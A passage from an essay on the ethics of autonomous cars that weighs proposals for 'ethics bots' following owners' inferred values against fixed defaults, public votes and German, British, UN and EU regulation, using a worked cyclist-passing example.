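These disputes matter for a car because other people bear the risks. Van de Poel (2025) observes in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* that research on when it is acceptable to impose risks on others has neglected moral uncertainty.

### A weak bot or a good default

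We can use the threshold rule to test the Etzionis' claim that even a weak ethics bot is better than none, by comparing such a bot with a well-chosen default. Suppose a bot departs from the default for 100 of 1,000 owners and is right about 60 of them. If each right departure gains one unit and each wrong one loses *c* units, the bot's net result compared with the default is a gain of 20 units if *c* is 1, a loss of 20 if *c* is 2 and a loss of 740 if *c* is 20.

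If the bot uses the default whenever its confidence is below the threshold, and its probabilities are accurate, it will on average do at least as well as if it always used the default. The Etzionis' claim is therefore right about a cautious bot. But given the correlations above, a cautious bot that relied on purchases would use the default for nearly everyone when a mistake could hurt a stranger.

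The same reasoning helps to choose the default. Each extra centimetre of room for a cyclist is better for owners who want more and worse for those who want less. If leaving too little room is *c* times as bad, per centimetre, as leaving too much, adding room is worthwhile until the share of owners who want less than the default reaches *c* ÷ (1 + *c*), the same fraction as the threshold. In the example where owners want 1.5 metres on average, the best default is about 1.59 metres when *c* is 2 and 1.83 metres when *c* is 20. A manufacturer would need to survey owners to find this distance, but wouldn't need anyone's purchase history.

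### Whether the confidence figures are reliable

The threshold rule works only if the bot's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that its inferences are right about 95 per cent of the time when it reports 95 per cent confidence. The evidence on inferring people's values doesn't establish this. Kosinski et al. and Kalimeri et al. reported AUCs, which depend only on how a program ranks people, so a program could exaggerate all its probabilities and keep the same AUC as long as the ranking didn't change.

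Some evidence suggests that language models will be overconfident. Park and colleagues' demographic simulations exaggerated the average correlation between survey answers from 0.12 to 0.36. Suppose a bot overestimates the correlation between an owner's score and her driving preference by the same amount. For an owner whose score is two standard deviations above average, it would report 78 per cent confidence that she wants more room than most people, when the correct figure is 60 per cent. With a threshold of 67 per cent, the bot would act when it should abstain.

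Researchers could correct such errors by comparing the bot's probabilities with owners' considered answers. If the bot reported 95 per cent confidence but was right only 90 per cent of the time, they would need about 200 owners for whom it reported that confidence to have a good chance of noticing. If the bot were that confident about only one owner in ten, the study would need about 2,000 people. Each would also have to answer the same questions several times, because a single answer may not be the one she usually gives.

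## Whether a car may follow its owner's ethics at all

A critic can accept everything the Etzionis claim about inferring people's values and still reject the ethics bot for decisions that put strangers at risk. Even if a bot knew exactly how an owner weighs her own safety against a cyclist's, the cyclist could object that he never agreed to let her decide how much danger he faces.

### The case for letting owners choose

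Drivers already decide how much room to give a cyclist. When a machine takes over the driving, somebody has to make that decision for it, and one reason to leave it with the person who used to make it is autonomy, or people's right to act on their own moral judgement. Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, quotes a German government commission's 2017 warning that the state would be acting "in a very paternalistic manner" if it prescribed one correct answer for life-or-death situations.

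An owner who chooses how her car behaves can take responsibility for that behaviour, which she can hardly do if an unknown engineer chose it. People also disagree morally about whether the car beside the parked van should minimise total risk or share the risk more equally. A single setting for all cars would make some owners travel in a car that acts against their convictions.

These reasons are strongest when the owner bears the consequences herself. In the original cyclist example, moving the car from position A, close to the cyclist, to position B, further out, raises the owner's risk of serious injury by 2 in a million and lowers the cyclist's by 3 in a million. Few people would complain if the owner insisted on B, because she would be accepting a risk for someone else's benefit. If she insisted on A, she would leave the larger risk with the cyclist, who has his own moral views and as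 much right to act on them as she has.

Bracanović makes a similar point about consent. A customer uses a delivery driver as a means of getting a pizza, but the driver has agreed to this and is paid for it. Nobody can presume that a pedestrian has agreed to die so that a car's passenger can live. The argument is weaker for small risks, because everyone who uses the roads puts others at some risk and arguably accepts some in return. But people presumably accept only an ordinary level of risk, not whatever level each passing car's owner thinks is right.

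### Who answers for the setting

Lin (2014) argues in *Here's a terrible idea* that if a carmaker used an adjustable ethics setting to shift the blame for hard choices to its customers, it would only transfer the responsibility, without helping anyone meet it. He adds that an injury resulting from a setting may count as premeditated if the person who chose the setting could foresee the injury. An owner who chose that outcome a month earlier does not have the excuse of a driver who swerves into someone in a panic.

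This conflicts with the legal argument for the ethical knob, which was that a passenger might plead necessity because her own life was in danger. She was in no danger when she set the knob, so a court would have to decide whether to consider her situation at that time or when the car acted on the setting.

An ethics bot makes it even harder to decide who is responsible, because the car's owner may never have seen the setting the bot chose. She can say that the bot misread her, the bot's maker can say that it only reported her values, and the carmaker can say that the car followed a lawful instruction. Asking the owner to confirm the bot's proposal would make responsibility clearer. It would also give an injured cyclist evidence that she knew how her car would treat him.

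### When every owner protects herself

Gogoll and Müller, whose 2017 article Bracanović discusses, argue that personal settings would leave people worse off even by their own standards. They consider crashes in which a car can save its passenger only by killing a larger number of other people. Owners who are willing to sacrifice themselves would eventually realise that selfish owners were taking advantage of them and switch to protecting themselves. More people would then die than if every car minimised deaths.

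The same thing can happen in everyday driving. Suppose everyone in a town is the car owner in one pass and the cyclist in another, with the risks from the original example. The table gives one person's total risk of serious injury, in millionths.

| Her own car's position | Everyone else's car takes B | Everyone else's car takes A |
|---|---|---|
| B, further out | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| A, close to the cyclist | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 4 = 5 |

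The first number in each sum is her risk as the car's occupant, and the second is her risk as the cyclist. Whatever the others do, choosing A lowers her total by 2. If all the owners reason this way and choose A, each faces a risk of 5 instead of the 4 she would face if they all chose B. This is a prisoner's dilemma. No owner can escape it by changing her own setting, so Gogoll and Müller want governments to prescribe a single setting for all cars that minimises harm to everyone affected.

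An ethics bot would not automatically produce this result, because it is supposed to follow the owner's moral views, not her interests. If most owners think B is right, their bots will choose B. However, the social-dilemma studies, in which people praised self-sacrificing cars but preferred to buy protective ones, suggest that many owners would change the setting. Bracanović also cites a poll in which 64 per cent of participants said they would sacrifice even a child to save themselves.

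The argument also assumes that the same people are at risk both in cars and on bicycles. Suppose that for every time an owner's car passes a cyclist, she is passed *q* times while cycling. Her risk is 3 + *q* if all cars choose B and 1 + 4*q* if they all choose A, so she is better off under a rule requiring B only if *q* is greater than two-thirds. An owner who never cycles faces a risk of 3 under that rule and 1 without it, so the rule makes her worse off even though it prevents injuries overall. To persuade her, a government would have to appeal to fairness towards cyclists rather than self-interest.

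Bracanović also rejects mandatory settings. He argues that a state that programs cars to kill one person to save several treats that person merely as a means, just as a selfish owner does. He thinks this would be true even if human experts could freeze time and deliberate over each crash before deciding who should die. He also argues that utilitarians, who judge acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, have reason to object. They generally oppose killing a healthy hospital patient to give his organs to five others, partly because people would become afraid of hospitals. He expects cars that sacrifice people to have similar side effects.

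His solution is to give cars no rules for choosing one life over another. That may be possible in rare dilemmas. But a car that overtakes a cyclist has to take some position in the road, and any position divides the risk in some way.

### Where the law leaves people free

The Etzionis would reply that their bot acts only where the law leaves people free to choose, and that the law already forbids seriously harmful choices. They add that societies constantly change what they regulate, and that legislators may adapt traffic law to the special features of driverless cars.

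The margin given to pedestrians, their own example of a decision that involves both law and ethics, is a good test. Suppose the law allows a car to pass a pedestrian at either 1 metre or 1.5 metres, and the risk of seriously injuring the pedestrian is 3 in a million at the smaller distance and 1 in a million at the larger. Suppose also that cars in a city make 100 million such passes a year. If bots choose the smaller distance for a tenth of them, those legal passes will cause about 20 more serious injuries a year than the larger distance would (10 million × 2 in a million).

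The law may leave such choices open for reasons unrelated to how harmful they are. Human drivers can't hold a gap to within ten centimetres, and police officers can't measure one from the pavement, so a precise rule would be hard to follow and harder to enforce. A driverless car can measure and record the gap. Legislators who wrote vague rules for human drivers never decided that software should be free to choose any gap those rules allow.

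The rules could be tightened once injuries appeared in the statistics, which the Etzionis would accept. A safer version of the proposal would let the bot widen the margin but never narrow it below a default that is safe for pedestrians. This would change little in the Etzionis' proposal, since the owner in their example wants a wider margin. An owner who cares less about pedestrians would get the default. The margin would still need an upper limit to protect oncoming traffic.

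### Settling the matter by vote

If owners shouldn't each choose their own car's ethics, the public could choose one set for all cars. Noothigattu and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018), using answers that about 1.3 million people gave on the Moral Machine website. A program first learns each person's weights from their choices, then averages everyone's weights into a single model. When the car faces a new dilemma, it uses this model to rank the available outcomes and picks the one that a vote would favour, even if the people whose answers trained the program never considered that dilemma.

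The method combines inferences about many individuals, so an error about one person largely cancels out among a million others. The result applies to every car, so no owner can impose her private view on a cyclist.

Averaging can give a different result from a majority vote, however. Suppose five people count their own risk 0.5, 1, 1, 2 and 6 times as heavily as a cyclist's. In the original example, an owner prefers A only if that ratio is above 1.5, so three of the five would vote for B. But their average ratio is 2.1, so a car that used the average would choose A for everybody because of one person's extreme view.

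A vote may not protect the people who bear a risk if they are a minority. If three-quarters of voters drive and never cycle, and all of them vote in their own interest, A wins even though it injures more people in total. Voters may be less selfish than that, and Moral Machine visitors tended to favour pedestrians over passengers, but a vote doesn't guarantee that cyclists will be protected.

A more general criticism is that a common opinion may be wrong. The Etzionis raise it against learning from crowds of drivers, and Bracanović raises it against democratic votes on car settings, comparing them to referendums on abortion, euthanasia and capital punishment, which don't settle whether any of these is right. That is true, but it also applies to legislation, which the Etzionis rely on to keep their bot from doing harm. A defender of voting can say that when people disagree, someone has to set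 the rule, and a fair procedure gives them a reason to accept a rule they think mistaken. Legislatures have some advantages over an online survey in this respect, because they debate in public, courts can protect minorities from them, and voters can remove their members.

### Safe cars and moral cars

Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins would avoid these questions by not building machines that reason about morality. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), they find none of the usual reasons for building such machines convincing, including preventing harm and earning public trust. In their view, engineers who want to prevent harm should make machines safe, which doesn't require giving them morality. The article provoked several replies, including the one in which the Andersons took part.

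Early results from driverless cars support the emphasis on safety. *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation document from Britain's Department for Transport, cites research by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. In 56.7 million miles without a human driver, Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and the company claims 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured cyclists. The department notes that the figures come from one company and from American roads. But if they are even roughly right, replacing the driver protects cyclists far more than a small change in lane position would.

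Formosa and Ryan answer that machines will increasingly work in complicated social settings, where they need some moral skill. They conclude that there are strong reasons to keep developing such machines responsibly, and that the useful question is which kinds suit which settings and purposes.

The cyclist example supports part of their answer, because it shows that greater safety reduces harm without settling how to divide the remaining risk. If better sensors cut every risk by 80 per cent, position A would carry a risk of 0.8 in a million for the cyclist and 0.2 in a million for the owner, while position B would carry risks of 0.2 and 0.6 in a million. Far fewer people would get hurt, but the owner's ratio would still have to be above 1.5 for A to be better.

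Even people who write safety rules have to make moral decisions. In May 2026, experts drafting a UN regulation on driverless cars considered a proposal to include animals in its definition of other road users. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), some questioned whether cars should then have to respond to insects, and the group agreed to explore the matter further. A car can follow whatever definition they adopt without doing any moral reasoning. On this point van Wynsberghe and Robbins seem to be right, because the car needs a good rule, and people can write that rule in advance.

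### What traffic law permits

German law places the strictest limits on whose life a car may favour. In 2017, a commission appointed by the transport ministry published twenty ethical rules for automated driving. The ninth prohibits any distinction by personal features, such as age or sex, when an accident is unavoidable. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, although it allows general programming that reduces the number of injuries. People who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved in creating them. Under these rules, an owner could not have her car kill a bystander to save her own life.

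The commission's report paved the way for a law on autonomous driving in 2021, which, as Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, observes, put Germany ahead of the rest of the world in regulating such cars. That law added new sections to the country's road traffic act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), which the legislature last amended in May 2026. A car with an autonomous driving function must have an accident-avoidance system that does three things:

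- It aims to avoid and reduce harm.
- If harm is unavoidable and the car must choose what to harm, it gives the protection of human life the highest priority.
- If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it does not weigh them by personal features.

An ethics bot therefore could not lawfully make a German car favour the young or the law-abiding, whatever its owner believed. The act is less clear about whether the car may favour its owner's safety, because being inside the car may not count as a personal feature, as age and sex clearly do. The provision applies only when some danger to life is unavoidable, and it gives no formula for dividing small risks during an ordinary pass. It also omits the commission's ban on offsetting victims. Kirchmair describes the act's treatment of moral dilemmas as "(non-)regulation".

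Under the German act, an owner has no say in when an autonomous car breaks a traffic rule. If the car can continue only by breaking one, it must stop safely. It may then propose a manoeuvre, such as crossing a solid line to get round a broken-down van, and a human supervisor decides whether to approve it. Passengers can switch the system off, but the car then stops in a safe place. But if a car still has a driver, she must be able to override the system at any time, so she can pass a cyclist in the way she thinks is right.

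British law relies on a general standard. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car travels safely if it meets "an acceptably safe standard" and legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. Section 2, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the transport secretary to publish principles for judging this, which must aim to make the cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

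The government collected evidence on these principles in the summer of 2025 and published ten draft principles in June 2026. Several concern matters the Etzionis would leave to the bot. Under the drafts, cars should follow the Highway Code, maintain safe margins and be considerate around pedestrians and cyclists. They should minimise risk to their occupants and to other road users, and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". A car that always passed close to cyclists to protect its owner would probably breach that last principle.

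The Highway Code advises drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist at up to 30 miles an hour, and more at higher speeds. If the final principles hold cars to this advice, owners could at most choose how much extra space to leave.

The Department for Transport decided against a numerical safety target, partly because early deployments would be too small to show whether cars had met it. Without precise figures, manufacturers have some freedom in how they meet the standard, and they could let owners make some of those choices. But the government authorises the vehicle, so a manufacturer would presumably have to show that every setting it offers is safe. The principles are still a draft, and the UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* targets the second half of 2027 for the secondary legislation.

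The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems in June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. Under the rules, a system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Its manufacturer must show that it poses no unreasonable risk, run an audited safety management system and monitor the cars after they go on sale. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the rules rely more on this evidence than on strict pass-or-fail tests. UN News expected the rules to enter into force within about a month, while the British consultation gave the date as early 2027.

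Neither the British nor the UN standard forbids personal settings as such, but both require the manufacturer to prove that the car is safe. This is easier with one way of driving than with thousands of inferred profiles, so a manufacturer would have a commercial reason to offer only two or three tested settings, or none.

### Records that reveal politics and religion

In the European Union, an ethics bot would also have to comply with privacy law before it sent any instruction to a car. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits processing data that reveal certain sensitive facts, including a person's political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, health and sexual orientation. A program may be able to deduce such facts from grocery bills and web histories, even though these don't look like sensitive data.

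In August 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on deductions of this kind in case C-184/20. A Lithuanian law required people in certain publicly funded posts to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published much of this information online. The declarations named the person's spouse or partner, so a reader could infer the person's sexual orientation. The court held that publishing information that indirectly reveals a sensitive fact counts as processing sensitive data.

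Later judgments make it harder for a bot to avoid the rule. In case C-252/21, which concerned Facebook, the court held in 2023 that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, so it would apply even if a bot's inferences were wrong. In case C-21/23, it held in 2024 that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data, even if the customer may be buying them for someone else. That reasoning doesn't make every purchase sensitive. Buying a packet of recycled paper, for example, probably reveals no protected belief. But programs like the one Kosinski and colleagues built sort people by party and religion, and an ethics bot that did so to infer a driving preference would very likely be processing sensitive data. An ethical profile might itself count as a record of philosophical beliefs.

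The GDPR allows such processing if the person gives explicit consent. Someone who wants an ethics bot could consent to the use of her own data, but she can't consent for the other people it describes. Her messages may reveal a friend's illness or a colleague's faith, and the records of a joint bank account include her husband's donations. The Etzionis' remark that advertisers use this information anyway would not be a defence in court.

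A bot's instructions to a car may also become evidence. The German act requires the keeper of an autonomous car to store data about accidents and near misses, including commands the car received from outside. An injured person can request the data he needs for a legal claim. If a bot had instructed the car to pass closer than usual and a cyclist was injured, the cyclist's lawyer might find that instruction in the data.

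Asking the owner directly raises far fewer of these problems. A carmaker can ask how much room she wants to leave a cyclist and store only that distance, without knowing how she votes.

### Whose ethics in a robotaxi

The Etzionis write mostly about a car with one owner, but many people who ride in driverless cars today do not own them. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. The company had roughly 4,000 cars in October. It reportedly plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

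Etzioni and Etzioni use "owner" to include users, so they would presumably let each passenger's bot instruct the taxi. Rides with a passenger aboard averaged 4.25 miles in the third quarter. A taxi might therefore give cyclists a wide berth for one passenger and pass them closely for the next, a few minutes later on the same street. Cyclists could not learn what to expect from it, but one of the British draft principles says driverless cars should behave predictably.

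In that quarter, Waymo's cars drove 47.9 per cent of their California miles with no rider aboard. An empty car has no passenger whose ethics it could follow and no occupant to protect. The number of people in the car can matter more than what any of them believes. In the cyclist example, suppose each occupant faces the lone owner's risk of 1 in a million in position A and 3 in a million in position B. If there are *n* occupants and each one's risk counts *k* times as heavily as the cyclist's, the weighted total is 4 + *nk* for A and 1 + 3*nk* for B, so A is better when *k* is greater than 1.5 ÷ *n*.

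| People in the car | Position if everyone counts equally | Weight on each occupant at which the choice changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | B, further out | None |
| 1 | B, further out | 1.5 |
| 2 | A, close to the cyclist | 0.75 |
| 3 | A, close to the cyclist | 0.5 |

An impartial taxi would therefore move closer to the cyclist when a second passenger got in. Some people will think this is right, since the outer position now puts more people at risk. Others will think a cyclist's safety shouldn't depend on how many strangers are sharing a taxi, so they will want the taxi to keep a fixed margin instead of calculating one.

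Two passengers may also disagree. Suppose one counts her own risk half as heavily as the cyclist's, and the other counts hers 1.2 times as heavily. The average is 0.85, which is above the threshold of 0.75, so the taxi takes A. But the result depends on the choice of unit, as it did for an owner unsure between two moral views. If the software instead averages how heavily each passenger counts the cyclist's risk relative to her own, the weights are 2 and about 0.83. Their average is about 1.42, which is equivalent to counting a passenger's risk 0.71 times as heavily as the cyclist's. That is below the threshold, so the taxi takes B.

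The company could let passengers choose the temperature and perhaps a slower, more economical route, but use the same margins around cyclists on every ride. The company would then decide those margins, within whatever limits the law sets.
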